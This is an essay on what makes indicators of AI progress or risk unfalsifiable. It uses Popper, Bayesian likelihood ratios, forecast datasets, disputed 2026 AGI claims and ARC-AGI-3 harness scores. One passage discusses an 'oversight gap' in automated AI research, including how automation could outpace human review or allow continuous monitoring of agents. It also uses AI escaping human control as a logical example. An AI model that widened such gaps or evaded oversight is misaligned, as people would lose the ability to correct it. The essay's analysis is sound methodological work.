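# What makes an indicator of AI progress or AI risk unfalsifiable

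## What an indicator says and what would count against it

An indicator of AI progress or AI risk is an observation that someone names in advance as a sign that an AI capability or danger has arrived or is near. Much of the argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though the term has no agreed definition) is about such signs. Companies publish the share of their code that AI writes, and sceptics name tasks that AI would have to master to change their minds. An indicator is unfalsifiable when no possible observation would count against it, or when its proponents would not accept any that did. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who used falsifiability to separate empirical science from other kinds of thought.

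### The parts of an indicator

An indicator combines two claims, and either can be false while the other is true. The occurrence claim is that the sign has appeared or will appear. The inference claim is that the sign is evidence about another event.

A flood warning makes the division easy to see: "The gauge at the town bridge will read above four metres at some hourly reading before noon on Sunday, and if it does so while the upstream dam is shut, the lower streets will flood within a day." Readings that stay at three metres until Sunday noon refute the occurrence claim and leave the link between gauge and streets untouched. A reading of four and a half metres with the dam shut, followed by a day of dry streets, refutes the inference claim. The warning has all the parts of a complete indicator:

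- The observable is the thing to look at, here the height of the water.
- The threshold is the value or state at which the sign counts as having appeared, here four metres.
- The measuring procedure is the fixed steps, test conditions and judge that decide whether the water reached the threshold. Here it is an hourly reading of one particular gauge.
- The date is the time by which the sign must appear (noon on Sunday). The further event needs a time limit too (one day).
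- The conditions are the circumstances in which the forecaster means the claim to hold, here a shut dam.
- The hypothesis is the further claim on which the sign bears, here that the lower streets will flood.

The warning "When the river gets high, trouble is close" is about the same river, but almost nothing that happens on Sunday could show it to be wrong.

### Popper's definition

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, defines falsifiability using basic statements, each of which reports a single observable event, such as a black swan on a certain pond. A theory is falsifiable if it unambiguously divides all conceivable basic statements, true or false, into two nonempty classes: those it contradicts, called its potential falsifiers, and those it permits.

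Popper adds that a theory asserts only that its potential falsifiers, the statements that would contradict it, are false. It does not assert that any of the statements it permits is true. A forecast that permits every outcome therefore asserts nothing, even if it sounds serious.

Being falsifiable is also different from having been falsified. Popper thought a theory should be rejected only when a reproducible effect refutes it, not because of a few stray contrary reports. Nobody can repeat the observation that tests a forecast about a single event, so the measuring procedure has to provide the assurance that repetition provides in physics.

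### Three ways to be unfalsifiable

Some claims have no potential falsifiers because of their logical form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist". A search that finds no unicorn does not contradict this claim, since there is always somewhere else to look. "An AI system will one day escape human control" has the same form, since an escape could always happen later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his related complaint that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis. He held that its power to explain everything, which looked like its great strength, was a weakness.

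Other claims have potential falsifiers but are unfalsifiable in practice, because nobody can run the test. Popper insisted on this distinction in a later book, *Realism and the Aim of Science*, where he treats falsifiability as a purely logical relation that doesn't depend on whether anyone can carry out the falsification. For example, a single obedient system would refute the claim "No AI system built with a million times today's computing power will obey its operators", but nobody can build a system of that size now. Such claims can become testable with time, as this one would if computing power grew far enough.

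People can also make a claim unfalsifiable by the way they defend it. Popper's example is a man who believes that all swans are white. Shown a swan of another colour, he replies that it cannot be a swan, because whiteness is essential to swans. No observation can now count against his claim. Popper therefore demanded that anyone who calls a theory scientific describe at least some observations that would make them give it up. His historical example was Marxism, which he thought had once made real predictions. He argued that when those predictions failed, its followers added assumptions to rescue it.

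The wording of an indicator does not show how its holders will respond to evidence against it. Popper conceded in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that logical analysis alone cannot settle whether a system of statements is open to refutation, because its defenders can always find some way to save it. He listed the usual ways and asked for a decision, made in advance, not to use them. Judging an indicator therefore requires both reading the sentence and looking at what its holders did the last time an observation went against them.

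### False, vague and hard to check

An unfalsifiable claim, such as "there is a unicorn somewhere", may still be true, and a falsifiable claim is not necessarily credible. Scientists have tested astrology and thoroughly refuted it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) points out against Popper, who used astrology as a clear example of pseudoscience. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Popper's criterion counts any crank claim as scientific if people can show it to be false. This is a strong objection to a definition of science, but it matters less for judging indicators, where the question is only whether evidence could show a claim to be false. "AI will cure every disease by next Tuesday" meets that standard, even though it will turn out to be false.

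Vagueness is a separate defect. A word such as "AGI" is neither falsifiable nor unfalsifiable on its own, because it asserts nothing. A claim that contains a vague word can still be falsifiable if some outcomes would clearly contradict it. For example, "the lower streets will flood badly tonight" doesn't specify how many centimetres of water make a bad flood, but it would be false if the streets stayed dry. A vague claim becomes unfalsifiable when the person making it can choose the threshold after seeing the outcome.

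Popper once mistook a theory that was hard to test for an untestable one. In 1976 he wrote that Darwinism was not a testable theory, because natural selection comes close to the tautology that survivors survive. Biologists replied that many predictions from natural selection had held up in the field and in the laboratory. In a 1977 lecture at Darwin College, Popper retracted his claim and called the theory testable, though "difficult to test".

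### The likelihood ratio

Popper's definition fits claims that rule something out entirely, but most inference claims about AI are probabilistic. If the forecaster says only that a high reading makes a flood likely, one dry street does not contradict the warning. Such a claim needs a measure of how strongly a sign bears on a hypothesis. This is usually the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

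Richards Heuer, who wrote on analytic method for the CIA, called the underlying idea diagnosticity and explained it with a patient's temperature in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A fever is good evidence that the patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause fever. In the chapter on competing hypotheses, he warns that much of the evidence people collect for a favoured explanation fits its rivals equally well. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's confidence in the explanation relative to those rivals.

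A worked case shows how small the effect of an impressive-looking sign can be. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis H a probability of 0.30. The sign E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false, so its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. The chance of seeing the sign at all is

P(E) = 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.27 + 0.56 = 0.83.

Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of H, first if the sign appears and then if it does not:

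P(H | E) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

P(H | not E) = (0.30 × 0.1) / 0.17 = 0.03 / 0.17 ≈ 0.18

The hypothesis made the sign 90% likely, but when the sign appeared, belief in the hypothesis rose by less than three percentage points from 30%. If the sign had not appeared, belief would have fallen by about twelve points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible updated beliefs average to the original 30%: 0.83 × (0.27 / 0.83) + 0.17 × (0.03 / 0.17) = 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30.

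This balance holds for any numbers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The average of the probabilities one expects to hold after looking must equal the probability one holds before looking. A passage that Econlib quotes gives a one-step proof. The prior P(H) is a weighted mix of P(H | E) and P(H | not E), so it lies between them, and if the presence of a sign raises the probability of a hypothesis, its absence must lower it.

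Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of this rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. A prisoner who showed fear was judged guilty, and so was one who showed none, since witches were said to feign innocence. A prisoner either shows fear or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 1 for witches and for innocent women alike. If witches are more likely than innocent women to show fear, they must be less likely to show none, so fear and its absence can't both be evidence of guilt.

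The absence of a sign may count only slightly against a hypothesis. Suppose a sign has a probability of 0.01 if the hypothesis is true and 0.001 if it is false. Seeing the sign raises a prior of 0.30 to about 0.81, but not seeing it lowers the prior only to about 0.298. Heuer advises analysts not to dismiss the possibility that an opponent is deceiving them merely because they see no evidence of it, since good deception leaves little evidence. His advice is consistent with this calculation as long as nobody treats the lack of evidence as proof of deception. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, came close to doing so in 1942, when he took the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans as an ominous sign. Yudkowsky replies that a hidden network of saboteurs might well bide its time, but the absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network.

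The absence of an expected sign also counts as evidence only if someone has looked for it. Heuer tells analysts who don't see a sign they expected to ask whether it did not happen, whether it is normally observable, whether someone is concealing it, or whether nobody looked.

### A running example

People often make claims like this invented one: "When AI systems start doing real scientific research on their own, loss of human control will be close." It combines an occurrence claim, that AI systems will start doing such research, with an inference claim, that people will soon afterwards be unable to correct or stop AI systems. It lacks nearly everything needed for events to confirm or refute it, even though it sounds like a testable warning.

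It is unclear what to observe, because research consists of many activities. Epoch AI, a research group, lists more than sixty tasks for AI research alone and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. "On their own" is therefore a matter of degree for each task, and the sentence does not specify which tasks count.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite Anthropic's figure that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. On Anthropic's scale, a model leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the results. The same work could be called either autonomous or supervised. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk, and report that neither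 Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold that would trigger limits.

Without a threshold, people can disagree about whether the sign appeared in a given year. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents received an open-ended safety research problem, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. A believer in the running example could date the sign to that month, and a doubter could answer that the agents had not chosen the problem. The Decoder reported in 2026 that, in Anthropic's own view, no AI system had yet designed its successor fully autonomously. In October David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered the question "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?"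 with "Not yet". The word "real" also lets a doubter reject any piece of machine research, as the man in Popper's example rejects a black swan.

The sentence also names no measuring procedure, and the obvious candidates are unreliable. One is to survey the people who work with the systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed such a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and finer-grained answer options, and cited research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

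In the inference, "loss of human control" could mean anything from one laboratory losing track of its agents for an afternoon to a permanent, worldwide loss. The inference also leaves out its conditions, which may determine its direction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight that people achieve. Automation could widen the gap, because AI systems produce more work than people can review and researchers lose their hands-on knowledge of the code. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave extensive logs, can work under continuous monitoring that no human employee would accept, and may free researchers' time for checking. Until the person making the claim in the running example says which conditions apply, nobody can tell whether its likelihood ratio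 is above or below 1.

Finally, the sentence gives no date by which AI systems must start ("when") or control must be lost ("close"), so no amount of time without these events would refute either claim.

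## Predictions without a date

The simplest prediction without a date is "AGI will arrive." It is true if AGI exists at any time in the future, so a single AGI system would prove it. No possible observation could falsify it, because however many years pass without AGI, it could still arrive later.

### Claims that something exists

Popper calls a statement strictly existential if it says that a kind of thing exists without limiting where or when, as "unicorns exist" does. "AGI will arrive" is narrower because it covers only the future, but it sets no date by which AGI must arrive.

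In a footnote to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper explains that a claim that something will eventually happen can't be refuted because it sets no limit on when. Two heads in a row refute "A tail comes immediately after every head", but no run of heads, however long, refutes "A tail comes at some point after every head", because the tail may still come later. A prediction about AGI can set a limit by including a date. "AGI will arrive before the end of 2032" will be refuted on 1 January 2033 if there is no AGI by then, provided that people agree on what would have counted as AGI.

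An existential claim can also become testable by being part of a theory. Popper's example is hafnium, element 72. The periodic table implied that it existed, but by his account every search failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his own theory. Some AI forecasts also rest on a theory. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes predictions that AI will arrive when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. A computer that matched the brain in this way without AI would count against them. Armstrong and Sotala object that the reasoning works only if building AI needs no new ideas, which the forecasters often fail to show.

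In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) answered critics who thought it perverse to exclude purely existential statements from empirical science. His example was the theory that there is a finite series of Latin couplets which, if someone pronounces it properly at a certain time and place, makes the Devil appear at once. Some of his positivist friends, who counted a statement as empirical if observation could verify it, replied that the theory was empirical and false. Popper also thought it false, but asked how they could know that from experience, since however many couplets someone tries, some other series might still work. He added that in an infinite universe such a statement is almost certain to be true, and that no observation could then lower its probability. He preferred to call the theory metaphysical, which left him free to reject it on other grounds.

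The critics have a point about the word "science", since finding things is a large part of scientific work. But whether an undated forecast counts as science matters less than the fact that it can be confirmed and never refuted. Popper's argument about probability also assumes that the places and times to search are unlimited. If a forecast says where or when something is likely to turn up, a search that fails to find it can reduce confidence in the forecast.

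### Claims that something will never happen

"AI will never do X" is a universal statement, the negation of an existential one. Popper compares natural laws to such prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine". One working machine would refute this, but no number of failed designs can prove it. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the ten-person 247, a prediction refuted by the first larger aircraft.

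When a believer predicts AGI without giving a date and a sceptic says "never", only the sceptic can be proved wrong. The believer deserves no credit for going decades without being refuted, because no other result was possible. Those decades don't prove the sceptic right either. Many sceptics, though, say only that AGI is "far away", which is as undated as "soon". If AGI appeared in eight years, they could still reply that eight years is a long time in computing.

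### Belief lost by waiting

Few forecasters are certain of a year, so a probability distribution over dates, including a probability for "never", is more realistic than a single date. Popper pointed out that probability statements are not strictly falsifiable, since a fair coin can land heads any number of times in a row. He also noted that physicists reject probability estimates in practice, by deciding to treat very improbable results as ruled out. A distribution over dates can be tested by degrees in the same way. The more probability the forecaster placed on years that have passed without the event, the stronger the evidence against the forecast.

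Suppose someone gives 90% to AGI coming and 10% to "never". If AGI is coming, the average wait is ten years, and the chance of arrival is the same in every year still to run, about 9.5%. The probability of t empty years is then e^(−t/10) if AGI is coming and 1 if it never comes. Bayes' rule gives

P(never | t empty years) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × e^(−t/10)).

After 10 years: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.331) ≈ 0.23

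After 20 years: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.122) ≈ 0.45

After 30 years: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.045) ≈ 0.69

After about 22 years without AGI, "never" becomes the more probable answer. A decade without AGI is e (about 2.7) times as probable if AGI is never coming as if it is, so each such decade multiplies the odds on "never" by about 2.7. The chance that AGI arrives within the next ten years also falls, from 57% at the start to 20% after thirty years without it.

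*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) applies the same calculation to the search for a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the probability that it is in the desk has dropped to 33%, while the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. A forecaster can likewise become less sure that AGI will ever come and yet think it more likely than before to come in the next year. That combination makes sense if AGI must come by some final year or not at all, just as the letter must be in one of the eight drawers if it is in the desk. In the worked case above, which has no final year, both probabilities fall.

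Falk and colleagues also describe a starting belief that failure does not weaken. Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, and he remains just as certain after smashing five without finding it. Similarly, someone who assigns zero probability to a predicted event never happening will remain certain that it will happen, however many years pass without it.

How fast belief falls depends on the shape of the distribution. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, starts from a 90% belief in the year 2000 and compares several shapes. Its formulas give these probabilities that AI will still come:

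| Distribution of arrival dates | None by 2030 | None by 2050 | None by 2070 | None by 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 2000–2100 | 86% | 82% | 73% | 8% |
| Bell curve around 2050, standard deviation 10 years | 90% | 82% | 17% | 0.0004% |
| Same chance every year, average wait 50 years | 83% | 77% | 69% | 55% |

The bell curve gives the boldest prediction of the three, and it has lost most of its support twenty years after its peak. The constant yearly chance is still above one half in 2099, so someone who holds that view runs little risk of being proved wrong in their lifetime.

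The table is also relevant to a common sceptical argument, that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI and are probably doing so again. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project partly because of this argument. Missed dates count heavily against a forecaster who put most of their probability on those dates, but only slightly against one who spread it over a century.

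### Starting the wait again each year

A forecaster can avoid the whole loss by re-estimating the wait every year. In the worked case, one empty year should raise the probability of "never" from 10% to 10.9%. If the forecaster instead repeats last year's forecast, that AGI has a 90% chance of arriving, with an average wait of ten years, "never" goes back to 10%. Doing this every year for thirty years keeps "never" at 10% when it should have risen to 69%, though each correction is less than one percentage point. "Soon" and "within a few years" have the same effect without any re-estimate, because the period they cover starts on the day someone uses them.

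Changing the estimate is not wrong in itself. Suppose a forecaster starts with 45% on an average wait of ten years, 45% on an average wait of a hundred years, and 10% on "never". After thirty years without AGI, "never" has risen only to 22%, while the ten-year wait has fallen to 5% and the hundred-year wait has risen to 73%. The forecaster can still give AGI a 78% chance of eventually arriving, but only by largely giving up the belief that it will arrive soon.

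New evidence can justify keeping both. A forecaster who holds "never" at 10% through a decade without AGI needs other evidence from that decade that is about 2.7 times as probable if AGI is coming as it is if AGI never comes. Progress in AI may well be evidence that strong, but the forecaster has to name it and defend the number, rather than just repeat the old forecast or explain that it was early.

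### Do AI forecasts recede?

Armstrong and Sotala looked for receding dates in a database of 257 AI predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Among those the paper treats as experts, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. The paper also reports a suspected motive for choosing a date about twenty years away, which is that the forecaster gets credit for doing relevant work but cannot be proved wrong during their career. The data gave little support to a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

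Armstrong and Sotala (2012) called the clustering among experts "weak evidence". Their conclusion that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's was later found to rest on a data error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data contained no column for experts. The paper had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

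AI Impacts, the project that published Grace's post, had sorted the forecasters into four groups by field. Armstrong counted each group's predictions, and Grace published his figures. The share of predictions that lay 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The overall share was 36%. The groups clearly differ, so the data no longer support the finding about expertise. Some clustering remains, but the 10-to-25-year band is 50% wider than the old one, and Armstrong described the data as "incredibly sparse".

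AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, allows a more direct check. If forecasters had agreed on a fixed year, the distance to it would have shrunk by one year annually. The correlation between the date of a prediction and its distance ahead was 0.13, so the distance did not shrink. But most of the forecasters wrote within twenty years of one another, so a trend would be hard to detect. The six predictions from before 1980 don't fit a constant distance either, because all six fell below the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The sample may also lean towards people with striking views, since the dates in the public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar groups.

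None of this shows that any individual postponed a predicted date. The predictions could cluster about twenty years ahead without anyone changing a date, if new forecasters kept joining in. AI Impacts also removed repeat predictions that the same person made within ten years, which are the ones most likely to show a postponement. Kurzweil, at least, described his date as consistent, which makes his forecast testable: by 2029, a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing in writing as convincingly as a person.

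### A sceptical forecast with a date and a number

In 2025 one sceptic put the probability of AGI before the end of 2032 at under 0.1%. This forecast is much easier to refute than "AGI is far away". AGI arriving by then would not strictly contradict it, since 0.1% is more than zero, but a rival forecast of 50% would have given that outcome at least 500 times the probability. Most people would then treat the sceptic's figure as refuted, which is the kind of practical decision Popper described.

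The sceptic would gain much less from being right. Reaching the end of 2032 without AGI is about twice as probable on a forecast of 0.1% as on one of 50% (0.999 / 0.5), and only 1.1 times as probable as on one of 10%. That outcome would barely distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, although the sceptic suggested that the true figure might be below even 0.01%. It would take thousands of forecasts like this one to check whether events rated at 0.1% happen once in a thousand times.

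It is also unclear which number to score. A sceptic who defended the same figure claimed to be more than 95% confident in it. If the other 5% covers the possibility that the real chance is 10%, the overall probability is at least 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, which is five times the stated maximum of 0.1%. The same sceptic's definition of AGI required a system to learn from as few examples as a person does, so a believer with a looser definition could announce AGI in 2031 while the sceptic disagreed. The forecast also covers only the years to 2032, so someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2040 can agree with it.

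## Terms without a threshold and scores without an agreed procedure

People can refute a forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain date only if they can agree on whether it has arrived. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that it had. Critics could neither confirm nor refute the claim, because neither man had said how capable a system must be to count as AGI. On the main benchmark in the dispute, the model in question scored either 63% or almost 100%, depending on which software testers used to run it.

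### Vagueness and ambiguity

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A man of 1.95 metres is tall and a man of 1.55 metres isn't, but someone can know that a man measures exactly 1.78 metres and still not know whether to call him tall. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. In "Meet me at the bank", "bank" may mean a riverbank or a business, and measuring either won't show which the speaker meant.

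Setting a cut-off makes a vague term precise, as when an airline reserves its legroom seats for people who are at least 1.90 metres tall. An ambiguous term instead requires a choice between meanings, and sometimes the context shows which one is intended. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had trained a model on "100K+" of Nvidia's chips, which come in racks of 72. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that the figure could refer to chips or racks. But 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips, far more than any known training cluster, so Huang almost certainly meant chips.

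Context doesn't settle the meaning of "AGI" in this way. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates generality, the range of things a system can do, from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares about generality, and in 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to the term, lists definitions that require $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy. It then adopts a different one, AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. No cut-off could reconcile these meanings, because a fully general system could still make no money.

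Ambiguity damages an indicator more than vagueness does. Some outcomes can still refute a vague claim, as dry streets would refute a forecast of bad flooding. If a word in the claim is ambiguous, an outcome that refutes the claim in one sense may confirm it in another, and the speaker can switch senses without appearing to change position.

### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify how to measure the total amount of work, so the definition is less exact than it looks, even if "most" means more than half.

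Imagine an economy of 100 people who all work the same hours. Sixty do care and manual work at $20 an hour, and forty do desk work at $50 an hour. An AI system outperforms people at all of the desk work and none of the rest.

Share of hours: 40 / 100 = 40%

Share of wages: (40 × 50) / (40 × 50 + 60 × 20) = 2,000 / 3,200 ≈ 63%

The system is AGI if one counts wages but not if one counts hours. Neither figure is close to one half, so the problem is ambiguity in the definition.

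Now suppose competition from AI pushes the price of desk work down to $5 an hour. Desk work's share of the economy's wages falls to 200 / 1,400, or about 14%, and the system no longer meets the definition, although it can do everything it could before. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages and regulation. Anyone using the charter's phrase as an indicator would have to use the prices of one particular year throughout.

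"Outperform" can mean better, faster or cheaper. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, praised the company's new model for filling out forms and working through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Ben Goertzel, who helped bring the term AGI into use, told Musser that he could do everything the model did, only more slowly. The two men could agree on every fact about the model's work and still disagree about whether it outperforms people.

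"Highly autonomous" has no clear threshold. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that an earlier OpenAI model moved some old playlists to Spotify for him, but he had to watch over it for three hours. The charter doesn't specify whether that counts as autonomous work. It also doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with, or whether physical work counts.

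People who repeat the definition sometimes change its threshold. Forlini gives OpenAI's old definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work *as well as or better than* humans. Replacing "most" with "all" makes the test much harder, while requiring the system only to match humans makes it slightly easier.

The charter's phrase still rules some things out. On every reading, a pocket calculator fails it and a system that did every paid job better, faster and more cheaply than anyone would pass. The systems of 2026 lie in between, so whether they pass depends on the reading. OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, could have quantified the claim, but the score tables on the new model's launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, don't include it.

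### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch page listed benchmark scores but didn't include a claim to have reached AGI. Greg Brockman made that claim at a briefing for reporters. When asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered "I think it might be about this model", and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

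Brockman had been just as flexible in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and named three candidates for the first one: the previous model, Astra, or the next model. He thought OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among them. This was his most testable claim, because a survey could ask people whether a model meets their own standard, and a majority answering no would count against him. Such a survey would measure opinion about the model rather than its abilities. Leaving the decision to each reader removes even that test, since a reader who thinks Astra falls short has not contradicted him.

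Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. The Next Web noted that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips that trained the model. This financial interest is a good reason to want a test that doesn't depend on Huang's judgement, though it doesn't make his claim false. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

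Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or an evidentiary threshold. This is true of Huang, but according to The Next Web, Brockman did use a definition. He described systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is another of OpenAI's formulas. That definition contains no threshold, and Johnson asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, what the system has to be smarter at, and with what tools.

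The AGI Society also found that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed. It distinguished Astra's work from that of another OpenAI model. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Outside experts had not yet examined the proof when the comparison appeared, and even if it holds, only the formalising and verifying are evidence about Astra.

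Huang had accepted a much more definite criterion in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said "forever". A value of $1 billion is a real threshold, but Huang read it loosely, so a company that reached it briefly and then collapsed would pass. Later in the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

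The word "could" also makes the criterion ambiguous. If it requires an actual company, people can look for one. In September the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that an AI-built business of that size was still "a hypothetical". If the ability to build one is enough, the lack of such a company doesn't refute the claim. Huang's September post didn't mention the criterion, so readers can't tell whether he still held to it.

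The replies from doubters have similar defects. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One example would prove him right, but an unsuccessful search could always continue, and "trivial" has no cut-off. Johnson did not believe that Astra was AGI, since there is no stable definition to judge it by. But that premise shows only that nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and also suggested that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. If the term is too poorly defined to matter, it is hard to see what he was describing as close.

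### Two scores for one model

A sharp threshold would not have settled the matter either. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it each position and passes back its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and preserves only the notes the model writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it compacts long histories so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

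| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose an indicator is "AGI is near when a model scores 80% on ARC-AGI-3." Astra fails at every effort setting with the Standard harness but passes at every setting with the Provider Adapter. The threshold is exact, but whether Astra meets it depends on the harness, which the indicator doesn't specify. At a threshold of 60%, the effort setting matters too, since Astra passes with the Standard harness at maximum effort and fails one step below.

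The foundation says that the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it. The Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. On that view, Astra's score of 62.7% counts against it, though the foundation doesn't specify what score would amount to solving the games. When it launched the benchmark, the foundation also warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and in September it said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

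People who reported the result often left out the harness. OpenAI put the 99.9% figure in the opening paragraphs of its launch page and the changed settings in a footnote. The page's comparison table sets that figure beside 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was scored with the official harness. Part of the 92-point gap may therefore come from the change of harness. A day after the launch, Fortune had to clarify Forlini's story to explain the conditions under which Astra got its score.

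### Excuses for a failed test

OpenAI had already found that the harness could lower a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol played the benchmark's games so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

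OpenAI's excuse for the failed test was a good one because it could be tested. OpenAI named two settings, explained how they could hurt the score, changed them and measured the difference. If the score had stayed at 13%, the excuse would have failed. Popper set a similar condition for additions to a theory, accepting them only if they made the theory more testable.

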